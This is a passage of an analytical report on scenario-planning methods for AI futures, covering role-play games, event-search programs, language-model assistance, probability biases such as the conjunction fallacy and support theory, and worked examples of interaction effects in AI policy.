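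The table makes all three exercises look better than they are, because it treats runs as independent and real runs are not. Avin warns that role-play depends strongly on the facilitator's skill and the participants' knowledge, and that gaps in that knowledge can derail the discussion. If a facilitator believes that treaties always fail, treaties may fail in all 43 games that person runs. Having two facilitators run the same game with similar players would at least show how large this effect is.

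Players may also already know the story. Somebody who has read *AI 2027* and then plays the head of an American AI company will expect that character to race. If the game ends like the story, that is weak evidence for the story. The AI Futures Project's exercises could become circular, since earlier ones shaped *AI 2027* and future players will probably have read it. People who have never read an AI scenario would make some naive moves, but they would be less likely to repeat a familiar plot.

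### A program that writes stories

Abdelwahed and colleagues built *Polyscene*, the program behind the simplified Shell example at the start of this report, to search through every sequence of events that an analyst's model allows. It doesn't favour any one storyline, but it also can't invent events that are missing from the model. It works in four steps, which the Shell example shows on a small scale.

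1. The analyst lists the facts that can change and the events that change them, each with its conditions and effects. The United States can resupply Israel only during a war, for example, and the cartel imposes an embargo only after the resupply.
2. The analyst states what each actor wants, what the organisation worries about and which facts distinguish one future from another. The cartel wants an embargo, Shell worries about the importing country's ability to buy oil, and the distinguishing facts are the cartel's unity and the war.
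3. The analyst, or a script that reads news and data, records the situation on the starting date.
4. The program searches for acceptable stories up to a limit on the number of events, and returns one for each outcome it can reach.

Abdelwahed and colleagues turned the usual advice about good scenarios into rules that the program can check. Every action must serve its actor's aims, directly or indirectly, or respond to another actor's move. Events must be connected, so a war that nobody responds to is not allowed. An actor can't act from a situation that the story has already passed through. The ending must change something the organisation worries about and differ from what it already expects.

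With a limit of three events, the Shell model allows 14 sequences, including one in which nothing happens. In ten of them, a war or a split in the cartel has no consequence. Two of the remaining four leave the country's ability to buy oil unchanged: the empty sequence, and one in which the United States resupplies Israel but no embargo follows. That leaves one sequence in which a war leads to a resupply and then an embargo, and another in which the cartel splits and the importing economy grows. Allowing a fourth event adds a third outcome, a war with a divided cartel.

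A war followed by a split can lead to that third outcome, and so can a split followed by a war, but the program returns only one of these sequences. Its results are therefore closer to a table of outcomes than to a tree of paths. An analyst who cares how a future comes about would need to ask for several stories per outcome, which the method could provide, though the list would be longer.

### Eight outcomes from January 2021

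For a larger trial, Abdelwahed and colleagues chose China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States. These countries make 15 pairs, and since each pair can be at war or not, there are 32,768 possible combinations of wars. The model has 65 types of action, based on a standard classification of political events in the news. Each pair is neutral, tense, hostile or at war. A threat makes a tense pair hostile, and war then starts only if one country masses its forces and strikes.

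A script set the starting position for 1 January 2021 from one week of news and from tables of facts such as alliances and sanctions. With a limit of five events, the program found eight outcomes.

| Wars at the end of the story | Which of these pairs fought by January 2026 |
|---|---|
| Iran–Israel | Iran–Israel |
| Iran–United States | Iran–United States |
| Iran–Ukraine | None |
| Iran–Ukraine and Iran–United States | Iran–United States |
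| Iran–Israel and Iran–United States | Both |
| Russia–United States | None |
| Iran–United States and Russia–United States | Iran–United States |
| Russia–Ukraine | Russia–Ukraine |

The eight outcomes involve five pairs of countries, and three of those pairs actually fought. None of the other ten pairs did. Picking five of the 15 pairs at random would have a 2 per cent chance of including all three that fought, so the result is clearly better than guessing.

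The search is not clearly better than reading the starting facts. On the first day, the model already had Iran hostile to Israel, Ukraine and the United States, American sanctions on Iran and Russia, and sanctions between Russia and Ukraine. Listing every pair with open hostility or sanctions gives the same five pairs without a search.

A search can add combinations of events to such a list, and here the results were mixed. The program found that Iran could be at war with Israel and the United States at the same time, as happened in June 2025. But Russia and Ukraine were also fighting that month, and no outcome contains all three wars. Raising the limit to seven events adds an outcome with both the Russia–Ukraine and Iran–United States wars, but none with all three.

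The events leading to an outcome can also be odd. In the story that ends with war between Russia and Ukraine, Ukraine first appeals to Iran for support against Russia. Russia then masses forces and attacks, as it did in reality, but in the real war Iran supplied Russia with attack drones. An official would have been right to prepare for the war, but watching for the story's early events would have meant watching the wrong relationship.

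### False alarms and missing factories

Iran and Ukraine did not go to war, and neither did Russia and the United States. A scenario need not be likely, so these are not errors in the way a failed forecast would be. But an organisation that prepares for five wars has less to spend on each. The hostility between Iran and Ukraine may have come from news about the Ukrainian airliner that Iran shot down in January 2020, since compensation for the victims was in dispute that week. If so, two of the eight outcomes came from one week's news about an accident.

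Abdelwahed and colleagues don't rank the outcomes, partly so that familiar futures get no advantage. But their limit on the number of events still favors outcomes close to the starting position, because it excludes those that take more events to reach. Raising the limit from four events to seven increases the number of outcomes from five to 11. A much higher limit would probably add wars with China, and eventually so many wars that the list wouldn't help anyone decide what to prepare for.

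A limit can also cut off the consequence that matters most. In a second trial, Abdelwahed and colleagues modelled four shipping routes and asked how disruption to each could affect a manufacturer that depends on it. For the Suez Canal, the program correctly included a future in which container ships avoid the route, as they did from December 2023 after attacks in the Red Sea. But none of its stories included a stopped factory, and in January 2024 Tesla, Volvo Cars, Suzuki and Michelin halted production at European plants because parts or materials were late.

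The model gives a manufacturer two units of spare stock. The factory stops only after six events (a disruption, three late deliveries and two withdrawals from that stock), and the limit was five. Even a limit of seven produced no new outcome. In reality, the stoppages came about a month after the ships changed course. The model counts a late delivery as one event however late it is, so a stoppage that came soon in reality was many events away in the model. This is a serious miss, because a manufacturer would want to know about stoppages more than anything else in the model.

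The program also reached some correct outcomes for the wrong reasons. Its ships avoid Suez because of a blockage that the authorities later clear, while real ships avoided it because of attacks. A company that prepared for the blockage might have stored a few weeks of parts, but the real diversion lasted at least two years. At the Panama Canal, a drought caused the real disruption, and the shipping company Maersk moved some of its cargo across the country by rail. The model has no railway, so its ships sail around South America instead.

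Abdelwahed and colleagues counted 11 shipping outcomes, three of which happened. They excluded a twelfth, the *Ever Given*'s blockage of the Suez Canal in March 2021, because they had used it to decide what counts as a closed route.

### Models written after the event

Abdelwahed and colleagues finished their models in 2026, when they knew what had happened, so they took several precautions against hindsight. They used only data from before January 2021 for the starting positions, took the shipping events from older research, and set the conflict model's thresholds using weeks in 2020. They present the comparison as an illustration, not an independent test.

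The choice of subjects can still reflect hindsight. Suez, Panama and the Strait of Hormuz are obvious routes to study, but few analysts would probably have chosen the fourth, the port of Baltimore, in January 2021, three years before a ship brought down the bridge at its entrance. The six countries are a more natural choice, but they still include three pairs that fought. If Brazil, Japan and Canada had replaced Iran, Israel and Ukraine, there would have been no wars between the countries for the program to find.

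The definition of war also changed. The script required at least 280 uses of force by each side in a week of news for the starting position, while a two-day exchange of strikes was enough for the results. Abdelwahed and colleagues explain that they could not repeat the news count in the same way for later years, but the looser definition makes a hit easier. They could answer most of these doubts by publishing a set of outcomes now for the years to 2031.

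An AI version would need its own list of events, such as the theft of a model or a ban on large data centres. The conflict model was able to use an existing classification, but for shipping, Abdelwahed and colleagues had to assemble the events from five sources, and the missing railway shows how easily an important event can be left out. Records of role-playing games would be a good source of events, since players have suggested moves that the designers didn't expect. The program could then search for combinations of those moves that no group had time to play.

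### Ranking stories by likelihood

IBM researchers presented an earlier program, the Scenario Planning Advisor, in 2018. As Abdelwahed and colleagues describe it, analysts first say what causes what and how likely each step is. The program then looks for the most likely chains of events that explain a set of warning signs and groups similar chains into scenarios.

A common way to turn a probability into a search weight is to take −ln(p), because adding these weights is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. A step with a 50 per cent chance has a weight of 0.69, so a chain of three such steps totals 2.08, while a single step with a 10 per cent chance has a weight of 2.30. The chain has the lower total, so the program would list it first, correctly, since its probability is 12.5 per cent. *Polyscene*, as used in these trials, gives every event the same weight, so it would reach the less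 likely single step first.

The ranking gives a company somewhere to start, unlike a list of eight unranked outcomes. But it depends on the analysts' probabilities, and people tend to misjudge the likelihood of events they have never seen. The cut-off could also exclude a combination that is unlikely but disastrous. A sensible compromise would be to search without a ranking, so that nothing drops out early, and then estimate probabilities for the outcomes that would hurt the organisation most.

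The two programs also group stories differently. In *Polyscene*, the analyst decides before the search which facts make two futures different. IBM's program groups the chains after they are finished. This might reveal a distinction nobody planned for, but it might also group a harmless chain with a disastrous one because most of their steps match.

### Language models in the workshop

Both search programs need a formal model, which takes expertise to write, while a language model needs only a request in ordinary words. In *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) tested whether a language model can help a team think of the effects of an AI product. They designed the assistance with 28 people in five workshops, then compared teams with and without it in ten more workshops with 54 participants.

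The teams considered either a chatbot companion or a system for deciding who receives a donated kidney. The study measured the quality of the effects they suggested, including how plausible and unusual these were, and participants reported how the session felt, such as whether they were anxious or in control. AI assistance improved both the results and the experience for the chatbot, but it made little difference to the results for the kidney system. Govers and colleagues take this as a sign that current AI may be less useful where a task needs deep expertise. AI has improved quickly, so repeating the experiment could give different results.

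The participants used AI less when generating ideas than when sorting them or choosing remedies. They valued coming up with ideas themselves. Govers and colleagues therefore recommend that AI give hints rather than solutions in the early stages, and step in only when a team is stuck. This is probably good advice for keeping people involved, but it means that teams rely on AI least at the stage when it could suggest a branch they had missed.

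The *Futures Wheel*, one of the methods in the study, follows chains of consequences. A team writes a trend in the middle of a page, such as chatbot companions becoming common, and asks what would happen next. It writes the answers in a ring around the trend, asks the same question about each answer, and continues until there are three rings. If every item leads to three others, the wheel has 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 consequences. Participants add an effect only if everyone agrees it is plausible, so one sceptic can block a surprising branch and everything that would have followed from it.

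A wheel traces many consequences, but they all start from a single development. The study compared teams with and without AI, but not single developments with combinations, so it can't show whether AI helps people find interaction effects. A small change to the method would help teams look for these effects. One team could draw a wheel for chatbot companions, another for mass unemployment, and a third for both together. Any effect that appeared only in the third wheel would be worth a closer look.

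### Language models as authors and players

A language model can also write whole scenarios. Abdelwahed and colleagues object that such stories read smoothly but often contradict themselves or contain invented facts. Their evidence is from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may well do better. Their own program guarantees that a story obeys the rules of its model, but a consistent story can still leave out a development, such as the railway in the Panama example.

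Variety is harder to judge by reading. A hundred stories about an AI race can have different names, dates and companies and still all end with one company in control. The method behind *Polyscene* suggests choosing the important facts in advance and counting how many different combinations of them the stories reach. For example, someone could ask a language model for a hundred stories about the six countries, starting in January 2021, and count the different sets of wars that occur. The model would need to have no training data from later years, because otherwise it might reproduce what actually happened.

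*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) uses language models as players in simulated nuclear crises between fictional states. The main attraction of this method for scenario analysis is that models can play thousands of games, which would be far too expensive with people. A move that players make in only 1 per cent of games will almost certainly appear at least once in a thousand games.

Running many games also makes it possible to measure interaction effects. Suppose a team wants to know how AI agents and open-weight models together affect the chance of a conflict. It runs a quarter of its games with neither, a quarter with only agents, a quarter with only open-weight models, and a quarter with both. If conflict happens in about half of the games, 43 games give an estimate of the interaction effect with a margin of error of roughly 60 percentage points in either direction, which is too wide to be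 useful. With a thousand games, the margin is about 12 points, small enough to detect a large interaction.

But that would be an interaction in how the language models play. In *AI Arms and Influence*, the models differed systematically, and the scenario's framing influenced their strategies. The setting is also deliberately artificial, with stylised weapons and fixed conditions for winning. A thousand games with one model also have the same weakness as the simulated expert panels, because the model's habits affect every result.

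If the results of any two games have a correlation of ρ because the same model plays both, then *n* games contain about as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.1, a thousand games contain about as much information as ten independent games. More games with the same model would hardly help, but games with different models would help if the models don't share the same tendencies. Analysts could then run a few games with people to check whether a human player would ever make the most surprising moves.

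## Does following more branches improve forecasts and decisions?

Games, search programs and language models can all supply more branches, but people who see more branches don't necessarily judge the future better. Psychologists have found that people give too little probability to possibilities that a tree leaves out and too much to possibilities that it describes in detail. Adding a branch can therefore correct the first error but cause the second.

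### Branches that nobody misses

In *Fault Trees*, first published in 1978, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (2012) showed people diagrams of the reasons a car might fail to start. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999), a book for CIA analysts, describes the version with experienced mechanics. The full diagram had seven branches, such as a weak battery, a faulty fuel system, vandalism and "all other problems". One group of mechanics imagined 100 cars that wouldn't start and estimated how many belonged to each branch. A second group did the same with a diagram that lacked three of the branches.

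The second group should have put all the missing cases under "all other problems", but it put only half of them there. Suppose the first group put 40 cars on the three branches and 6 under "all other problems". The second group should then have put 46 cars in the last category, but it would have put only 26 there. It would have put the other 20 on the branches still shown, making a weak battery, for example, look like a more common cause than it is. The error was much larger among people who weren't mechanics.

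Some of this may be sensible, because people can reasonably assume that a researcher's diagram lists the main causes. That assumption is less reasonable for mechanics, who know from their own work why cars fail to start.

Readers of AI scenarios are probably more like the non-mechanics. An official who reads the five British scenarios for 2030 is likely to underestimate the chance of a future outside them, such as one with the extremely capable open models that the team dropped in its revision. A sixth scenario could cover that omission, but a published estimate of the chance that none of the scenarios comes close would help with all omissions.

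Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people considered a cause more important when the tree showed it as two branches instead of one. Adding detail to the tree had only small effects. So if an author divides an AI takeover into three branches and leaves mass unemployment as one, readers may worry more about a takeover without having seen any argument that they should.

### Why described branches gain weight

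Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed an explanation. People judge descriptions of events, and two descriptions of the same event can bring different amounts of evidence to mind. If s(A) is the *support* for a description, meaning the strength of that evidence, the judged probability of A against its alternative B is

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Splitting A into two separate parts, A₁ and A₂, can only add support, because each part reminds people of something that the general description didn't:

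s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

Suppose an official gives "a major AI disaster by 2035" a support of 2 and "no major AI disaster" a support of 8. Her judged probability of a disaster is 2/(2 + 8), or 20 per cent. She then reads a report that splits the disaster into a cyberattack, an engineered virus and a financial crash, each with a support of 1. The total support for a disaster rises to 3, and its judged probability rises to 27 per cent. If the report instead splits "no major AI disaster" into three reassuring stories with a support of 4 each, the judged probability of a disaster falls to 14 per cent. If the report splits both, the judged probability is 3/(3 + 12), which is 20 per cent again.

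Describing only one side in detail therefore does more harm than describing both that way. The British scenarios of 2023 left out futures that were largely benign, so a reader who used them to judge how likely trouble was would have seen only the troubled futures broken down into separate scenarios.

Tversky and Koehler tested whether people's estimates add up to more than 100 per cent only because people take a researcher's mention of a possibility as a hint that it matters. They asked people to estimate what share of couples have a certain number of children, and used the last digit of each person's own phone number as that number. Nobody could mistake a random digit for a hint, but the estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100 per cent.

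### A better story that is less likely

Amos Tversky had earlier studied a related error, now called the *conjunction fallacy*, with Daniel Kahneman. In July 1982, they questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two superpowers would then suspend relations.

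An invasion and a suspension of relations together can't be more likely than a suspension alone, because relations are suspended in every future where both happen. Yet the forecasters' average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.47 per cent for both together and 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone. The effect was smaller for a 30 per cent fall in American oil consumption, which they put at 0.22 per cent alone and 0.36 per cent together with a dramatic rise in oil prices. A price rise is an obvious cause of lower consumption, so forecasters had probably considered it even when the question didn't mention it.

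Each forecaster saw only one version of the question, so nobody gave two contradictory answers. The two averages can't both be right, but the experiment doesn't show which was wrong. People who rated the suspension alone may have failed to think of Poland, much as the mechanics failed to think of the missing branches. If so, the longer question filled in that omission as well as telling a more persuasive story. Similarly, *AI 2027* may make a reader more worried by pointing out a real danger or just by making a familiar one vivid.

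Tversky and Kahneman found ways to reduce the error. They asked students in British Columbia to estimate the percentage of men who had had a heart attack and the percentage who both were over 55 and had had one.

| Form of the question | Students who gave the narrower group the higher figure |
|---|---|
| Percentages | 65% |
| Percentages, after first estimating how many men were over 55 | 31% |
| Numbers out of 100 men | 25% |
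| Numbers out of 100 men, with an estimate of how many were over 55 | 11% |

Scenario writers could easily copy both changes. Instead of asking how likely it is that a treaty is signed and China then breaches it, they could ask in how many of 100 futures there is a treaty, and in how many of those China breaches it. This would make the answers more consistent but not necessarily accurate, because nobody can survey 100 futures the way a doctor can survey 100 men.

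### Experts whose probabilities reached 158 per cent

The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested whether imagining scenarios helps experts forecast. His 2005 book, *Expert Political Judgment*, covers 284 people who made their living commenting or advising on politics and economics. He had collected 82,361 forecasts by 2003, according to *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment* (Tschoegl and Armstrong, 2007). The experts did barely better than well-informed non-experts, if at all. Tetlock's "foxes", who draw on many ideas, usually did better than his "hedgehogs", who interpret everything through one theory, but neither group beat simple statistical rules.

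Companies pay consultants to run scenario exercises because they expect the exercises to reduce overconfidence. Tetlock had his experts imagine different ways Canada might break up and different futures for the Japanese economy. According to the economics website Econlib (2006), the experts' probabilities added up to about 100 per cent before the exercise, but afterwards the average expert's probabilities for Canada totalled 158 per cent. Foxes who specialised in the topic made the largest errors, although foxes were otherwise the better forecasters.

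Dividing every probability by 1.58 brings the total back to 100 per cent, but doesn't correct the bias in the estimates. In this invented example, an expert thinks hard about two ways Canada might break up and hardly at all about how it might stay together.

| Outcome | Before the exercise | After | After, scaled to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada stays united | 80% | 82% | 52% |
| Quebec leaves and the rest stays together | 15% | 45% | 28% |
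| The rest breaks up too | 5% | 31% | 20% |

The scaled figures are consistent, but they lower the estimated chance that Canada stays united from 80 to 52 per cent without any new information about Canada. LeCompte, in *Expert Political Judgment*, a summary of the book for investors, writes that foxes tended to move towards this kind of answer when they learned that their figures were inconsistent, while hedgehogs tended to return to their original figures. The exercise also inflated the probabilities of scenarios of change more than those of scenarios in which things stayed the same, and more detail made the problem worse.

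It's less certain that the exercises made forecasts less accurate. Econlib presents this as a finding, while LeCompte writes that the evidence is limited. LeCompte's description is more convincing, because the test covered only two subjects and Canada did not break up. Any method that raises estimates of the probability of upheaval will look inaccurate when no upheaval comes. If Tetlock had run the exercise on the Soviet Union in 1988, the same higher probabilities might have improved the experts' forecasts.

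Scenario exercises also had one clear benefit, which was to partly correct experts' memories of their own forecasts. Experts tend to remember their past forecasts as more accurate than they were. After working through other ways that events could have gone from the conditions at the time, they remembered something closer to what they had actually predicted. Someone who wants to learn from an old forecast of AI progress needs to remember it correctly, so even people who distrust scenarios as forecasts may have a good reason to write them.

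### Whether plans improve

Officials who overestimate a scenario's probability can still end up with a better plan. *The Rise of the Futurists* (Montgomery and Nelson, 2020), published by the Brookings Institution, gives the example of *Dark Winter*, a smallpox exercise held in the United States in 2001. The exercise showed that hospitals had no spare capacity for a sudden wave of patients, that state and federal authorities would clash, and that policymakers had few responses to choose from. These problems would matter in other epidemics too, so the lessons didn't depend on how likely a smallpox attack was.

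But this case has no comparison group. A survey of hospital beds might have found the same shortage more cheaply, though it would probably have missed the clash between authorities. Finding a weakness also doesn't ensure that anyone acts on it. At Shell, most of the critical decision centres had still not acted on the oil scenarios months after the planners presented them.

Sometimes scenarios change decisions for the worse. Montgomery and Nelson cite the neuroscientist Nancy Kanwisher, who noted that 90 per cent of RAND's nuclear war scenarios in 1960 began with a surprise attack on the United States, although such an attack was very unlikely. Planning for surprise encourages a government to keep its missiles ready for immediate launch and to put speed first when making decisions. Both make an accidental war more likely. A larger set of scenarios would not have helped if nine out of ten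 still started the same way.

Who takes part may matter as much as how many scenarios they discuss. Tschoegl and Armstrong warn that experts who meet in an unstructured group become more confident without becoming more accurate. They also describe experiments by Nemeth and colleagues in 2001, in which people who sincerely held a minority opinion made others think harder about opposing arguments than people who only played devil's advocate did. Participants in an AI workshop might therefore learn more from one person who expects progress to stall than from an enthusiast asked to argue that it will. Buterin's objection to *AI 2027* was this kind of dissent, because he believed in the defences he described.

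These experiments measured how people think, and the cases of Shell and *Dark Winter* show what some organisations learned. Neither kind of evidence compares the decisions of organisations that used scenarios with those of similar organisations that didn't. Scenarios could plausibly improve decisions, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence that they can inflate people's probability estimates.

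### Brookings against "futurethink"

Montgomery and Nelson use "futurethink" for the habit of predicting the effects of AI and other new technologies from fictional scenarios. They argue that governments adopted it because they feared another failure of imagination like the one before the attacks of 11 September 2001. Officials had received warnings that terrorists might use aircraft as weapons, but thought the plot so unlikely that they treated its probability as zero.

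Scenario writers respond to such failures by asking what could happen and how bad it would be, without estimating how likely it is. Montgomery and Nelson call this *possibilistic* thinking, a term from the sociologist Lee Clarke. They think it avoids some mistakes but not others. Officials may fixate on the first scenario they read, prefer the one that matches what they already believe, or fear a catastrophe so much that they ignore how likely it is. The conjunction fallacy also makes the most detailed story look the most probable.

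The essay grants that deliberately thinking through several scenarios is better than letting a famous one shape people's expectations unnoticed. It recommends spreading attention over many scenarios, bringing in technical experts and keeping each scenario as close to the real world as possible.

Minimal change is good advice for a scenario about next year, but it can exclude too much when a technology moves fast. In 2020, Montgomery and Nelson warned against assuming machine learning approaches that didn't yet exist. New training methods have appeared since then, and anyone who followed the rule strictly would have left them out of any scenario for 2026. Montgomery and Nelson's example of an exotic scenario is also a poor one. The story of an AI that is built to make paperclips and exterminates humanity illustrates the danger of an AI that deliberately seizes power, and it uses an absurd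 goal to show that the goal hardly matters. They call the story extraordinarily implausible and contrast it with that same danger, which they consider more likely.

People who make scenarios for governments usually reply that they are preparing officials and shouldn't be judged on predictions they never made. Girven described RAND's crisis games this way, and the British and OECD teams gave no probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman accepted part of this defence. They thought scenarios could stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome was feasible, but could be highly misleading as the main way to assess probabilities.

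The reply works as long as nobody has to choose between preparations. Suppose a backup system costs £10 million and would prevent £500 million of damage in a particular cyberattack. It is worth buying if the chance of that attack is above 2 per cent. If a vivid story raises an official's estimate from a correct 1 per cent to 5 per cent, she will waste the money. If the true chance is 5 per cent and no scenario mentions the attack, she may wrongly decide not to buy the system. Even a scenario without a stated probability affects her estimate.

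This error matters less for preparations that help in many scenarios. The players in RAND's Robot Insurgency wanted backups for critical infrastructure, which would be useful whether China, terrorists or a rogue AI had attacked. An official who overestimates the chance of a rogue AI and buys backups loses little if the attacker turns out to be China, but she may lose far more if she spent the same money on something that only works against an AI. Tschoegl and Armstrong similarly conclude from Tetlock's results that decision makers should invest heavily in contingency plans because experts forecast so badly.

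### The record on AI so far

Kokotajlo can't rely on this defence, and doesn't try to, because he puts dates on events and invites others to score them. In 2021, before working on *AI 2027*, he published *What 2026 looks like*, a story describing each year up to 2026. It anticipated the rise of chatbots, models that reason step by step before they answer, and the use of more computing power when answering. These predictions were much more specific than saying that AI would improve, and they are the main reason people took *AI 2027* seriously.

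*AI 2027* was less accurate at first about the speed of progress. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that progress on the measurable quantities had run at very roughly 65 per cent of the story's pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. At that pace, an event that the story places two years after its publication in April 2025 would happen after about three years, in spring 2028. The pace in the story isn't constant, so this is only a rough guide.

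The theft of Agent-2, the automation of OpenBrain's research and the choice between racing and slowing down are the scenario's most distinctive events, but they are set in 2027 and can't be scored yet. The story mostly extends existing trends through 2025 and 2026, so accurate forecasts for those years are weak evidence for the later part, which depends on how governments and companies respond to each other.

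Most other forecasters underestimated AI progress. In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count it reached $100 billion in July. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, predicted that models would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of the year, but they reached 94 per cent by September.

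Tetlock's experts tended to predict too much political change, so an exercise that made change look likelier would usually have made their forecasts less accurate. The forecasters whom Todd scored predicted too little change in AI, so the same exercise might have helped them. Reading a vivid story about rapid progress may have been useful to superforecasters even if it inflated their probabilities, because those probabilities had started out too low.

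But 18 months of one technology is a small sample. If AI progresses faster than expected, forecasts of revenue, test scores and adoption will all be too low, so 50 such misses are much weaker evidence than 50 independent ones. The lesson also applies more to the speed of AI progress than to society's response. A forecaster could correctly raise her estimate of next year's test scores and still overestimate the chance of a treaty, a war or a government takeover of the AI companies. Those events look more like the political events in Tetlock's study.

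### One accurate path is not a test of branching

Some stories will prove accurate by luck. Suppose 50 people each write a story with ten yes-or-no predictions, and each prediction independently has an even chance of coming true. Each author has a 5.5 per cent chance of getting at least eight right, but there is a 94 per cent chance that at least one of the 50 will. Readers will remember that author and forget the other 49. Luck is a less convincing explanation for the accuracy of Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like*, since several of its predictions would have seemed to have much less than an even chance in 2021. The more natural conclusion is that he understands AI well.

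That conclusion is about a forecaster, though, not a method. *What 2026 looks like* follows a single path, so its success can't show that following several would have been better. If anything, it shows that a well-informed person can forecast well without branching. Todd's scores don't settle the question either, because he grouped forecasters by who they were. Showing that branching helps would require comparing forecasters of similar skill who did and didn't use it. The comparison would also need to include a simple rival method, as the test of *Polyscene* on past wars showed.

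Most of a branching analysis also can't be checked against events, because most branches depend on conditions that never occur. If American export controls lead China to merge its AI research, *AI 2027* will have predicted that sequence correctly. But nobody will learn whether China would have merged its research without the controls, which an official needs to know when deciding whether to keep them.

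### If the system can't be predicted

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that more data and better methods may never be enough to predict some outcomes. The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously* summarises his working paper on whether AI could make central planning succeed where human planners failed. Sunstein thinks it couldn't, because nobody can collect enough data to predict what happens next in a system whose parts influence one another. He takes the strongest form of this claim from a 1964 essay by the economist Friedrich Hayek, who wrote of an "actual impossibility".

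Sunstein's main evidence is a challenge in which 160 research teams used machine learning to predict what would happen to families with unmarried parents over the following year. The teams had years of unusually detailed data, but their models did only slightly better than chance. He attributes this to the countless small influences that shape a person's life, including other people's lives. For example, whether two people fall in love may depend on the weather that morning and on what happened to each of them as children.

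A planner rarely needs to know what will happen to one family. If 10,000 people each toss a fair coin, no one can predict any particular toss, but the number of heads will almost certainly be between 4,800 and 5,200. Similarly, a government could predict fairly well how many workers will retrain without knowing which ones. Sunstein's example therefore doesn't show that large-scale outcomes are unpredictable.

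Influence between people brings the difficulty back. Suppose 10,000 workers each have a 50 per cent chance of retraining, but they copy each other, so that any two decisions have a correlation of ρ. The standard deviation of the share who retrain is then

√(¼ · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n))

where n is the number of workers. With no copying, this is half a percentage point. With a correlation of only 0.1, it is about 16 points, and ten million workers would hardly reduce it. The government would have to plan for anything from about 20 to 80 per cent, even though it knew each worker's chances exactly. AI companies watch each other closely and so do governments, so many of the outcomes in AI scenarios are probably of this kind.

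Sunstein accepts that AI might sometimes predict that an outcome is truly impossible and that, with rich enough data, it might give an accurate range of probabilities even in a complex system. Better data could narrow some of these ranges, though he expects others to stay wide. These concessions leave useful work for scenario analysis, and analysts already rule out some impossible outcomes when they delete combinations that contradict themselves.

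The second uses a wide range as a basis for planning. In the retraining example, a government can write one story for each end of the range, then check whether the benefits budget lasts if only 20 per cent of workers retrain and whether the colleges have enough places if 80 per cent do. Writing more stories won't help it find out how many workers will retrain.

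## What would a deeper analysis have to show?

A demand to "go deeper" is hard to meet because it doesn't specify what would count as deeper. A story can run to a hundred pages without comparing two branches, and a table of 15 million combinations can still contain no interaction effects, as happened when Kilian and colleagues averaged their survey ratings. The demand is more useful as a list of requirements that readers can check without being experts on AI.

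| Requirement | What a reader can check |
|---|---|
| Developments and states | The authors list each uncertain development and the states it can take |
| Reasons for deletions | They mark each discarded combination as impossible, unlikely, unimportant or left out for space |
| Responses | They state what each party that loses from a change does about it |
| Order and timing | They state whether the same developments in another order would end differently |
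| Outcome measure | Two readers would agree on whether the outcome rose or fell |
| A result that a one-step list gets wrong | They print the list's prediction next to their own |
| Causal account | They name the steps that produce the result, so a critic can dispute one of them |
| Changed assumptions | They say which changes would remove the result |
| Early signs | They name something people could observe soon that is likelier on one branch than on another |

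The British scenarios for 2030 do well on the first requirement, with six uncertainties on five-point scales, but the team didn't publish its reasons for deleting 19 combinations in 2023. *AI 2027* does well on responses and order but says much less about the paths it leaves out.

### A third development

The invented example at the start of this report showed how AI agents (A) and cheap, strong open-weight models (B) change an index of how concentrated the income from AI is. We now add C, a set of licensing rules under which anyone who offers a strong model for download needs a licence and is liable for what users do with it. The rules hinder open-weight models without banning them. The values are again made up.

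| | Without C | With C | Effect of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither A nor B | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| A only | 50 | 60 | +10 |
| B only | 25 | 30 | +5 |
| A and B | 20 | 55 | +35 |

Licensing nearly triples the index once A and B both hold, but it changes nothing by itself. A one-step list therefore omits it, and an official who relied on the list would conclude that licensing does not affect who gets the income.

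The interaction effect of A and B is −25, as before. The same formula gives the other two pairs:

- A and C: 60 − 50 − 30 + 30 = +10
- B and C: 30 − 25 − 30 + 30 = +5

The three-way term is the part of the last cell that the single effects and the pairs together fail to predict:

f(ABC) − f(AB) − f(AC) − f(BC) + f(A) + f(B) + f(C) − f(none) = 55 − 20 − 60 − 30 + 50 + 25 + 30 − 30 = +20

The effect of licensing when A and B hold is then 0 + 10 + 5 + 20 = 35.

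Going one level deeper can make a prediction worse. Adding up the single effects predicts an index of 45 when all three developments happen. Including the pairwise effects lowers the prediction to 35, further from the true value of 55. The earlier sign reversal also depends on licensing. With licensing rules in place, agents raise the index from 30 to 55 even when open-weight models exist.

The causal account might go as follows. While agents do little work, there is little income to compete for, so the rules hardly matter. Once agents do most software work, competition from free models keeps the price of that work near the cost of computing. Licensing removes most of this competition, because small firms can't afford the liability and their customers go back to a few large sellers. The index stays a little below 60 because some open-weight developers still get licences. A critic could challenge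 a specific step in this account, for example by showing that insurers would cover small firms cheaply.

The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025) asks advocates for stories, but one such story would fill in only one cell. To show what licensing does, an author also needs the same story without the licensing rules.

The account also has to remain correct after people respond to the changes. Higher prices give software firms a reason to run unlicensed copies, or to buy the work from a country without the rules. If these responses restored half of the lost competition, and the index moved in proportion, the index would settle at about 37 instead of 55.

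The order of the developments matters too, and the cell for all three combines six possible orders. If the models come before the rules, for example, thousands of businesses will already depend on the models when parliament debates the rules, and those businesses will lobby for exemptions. An author who expects the order to change the outcome needs more than one value for that cell.

### When the finding disappears

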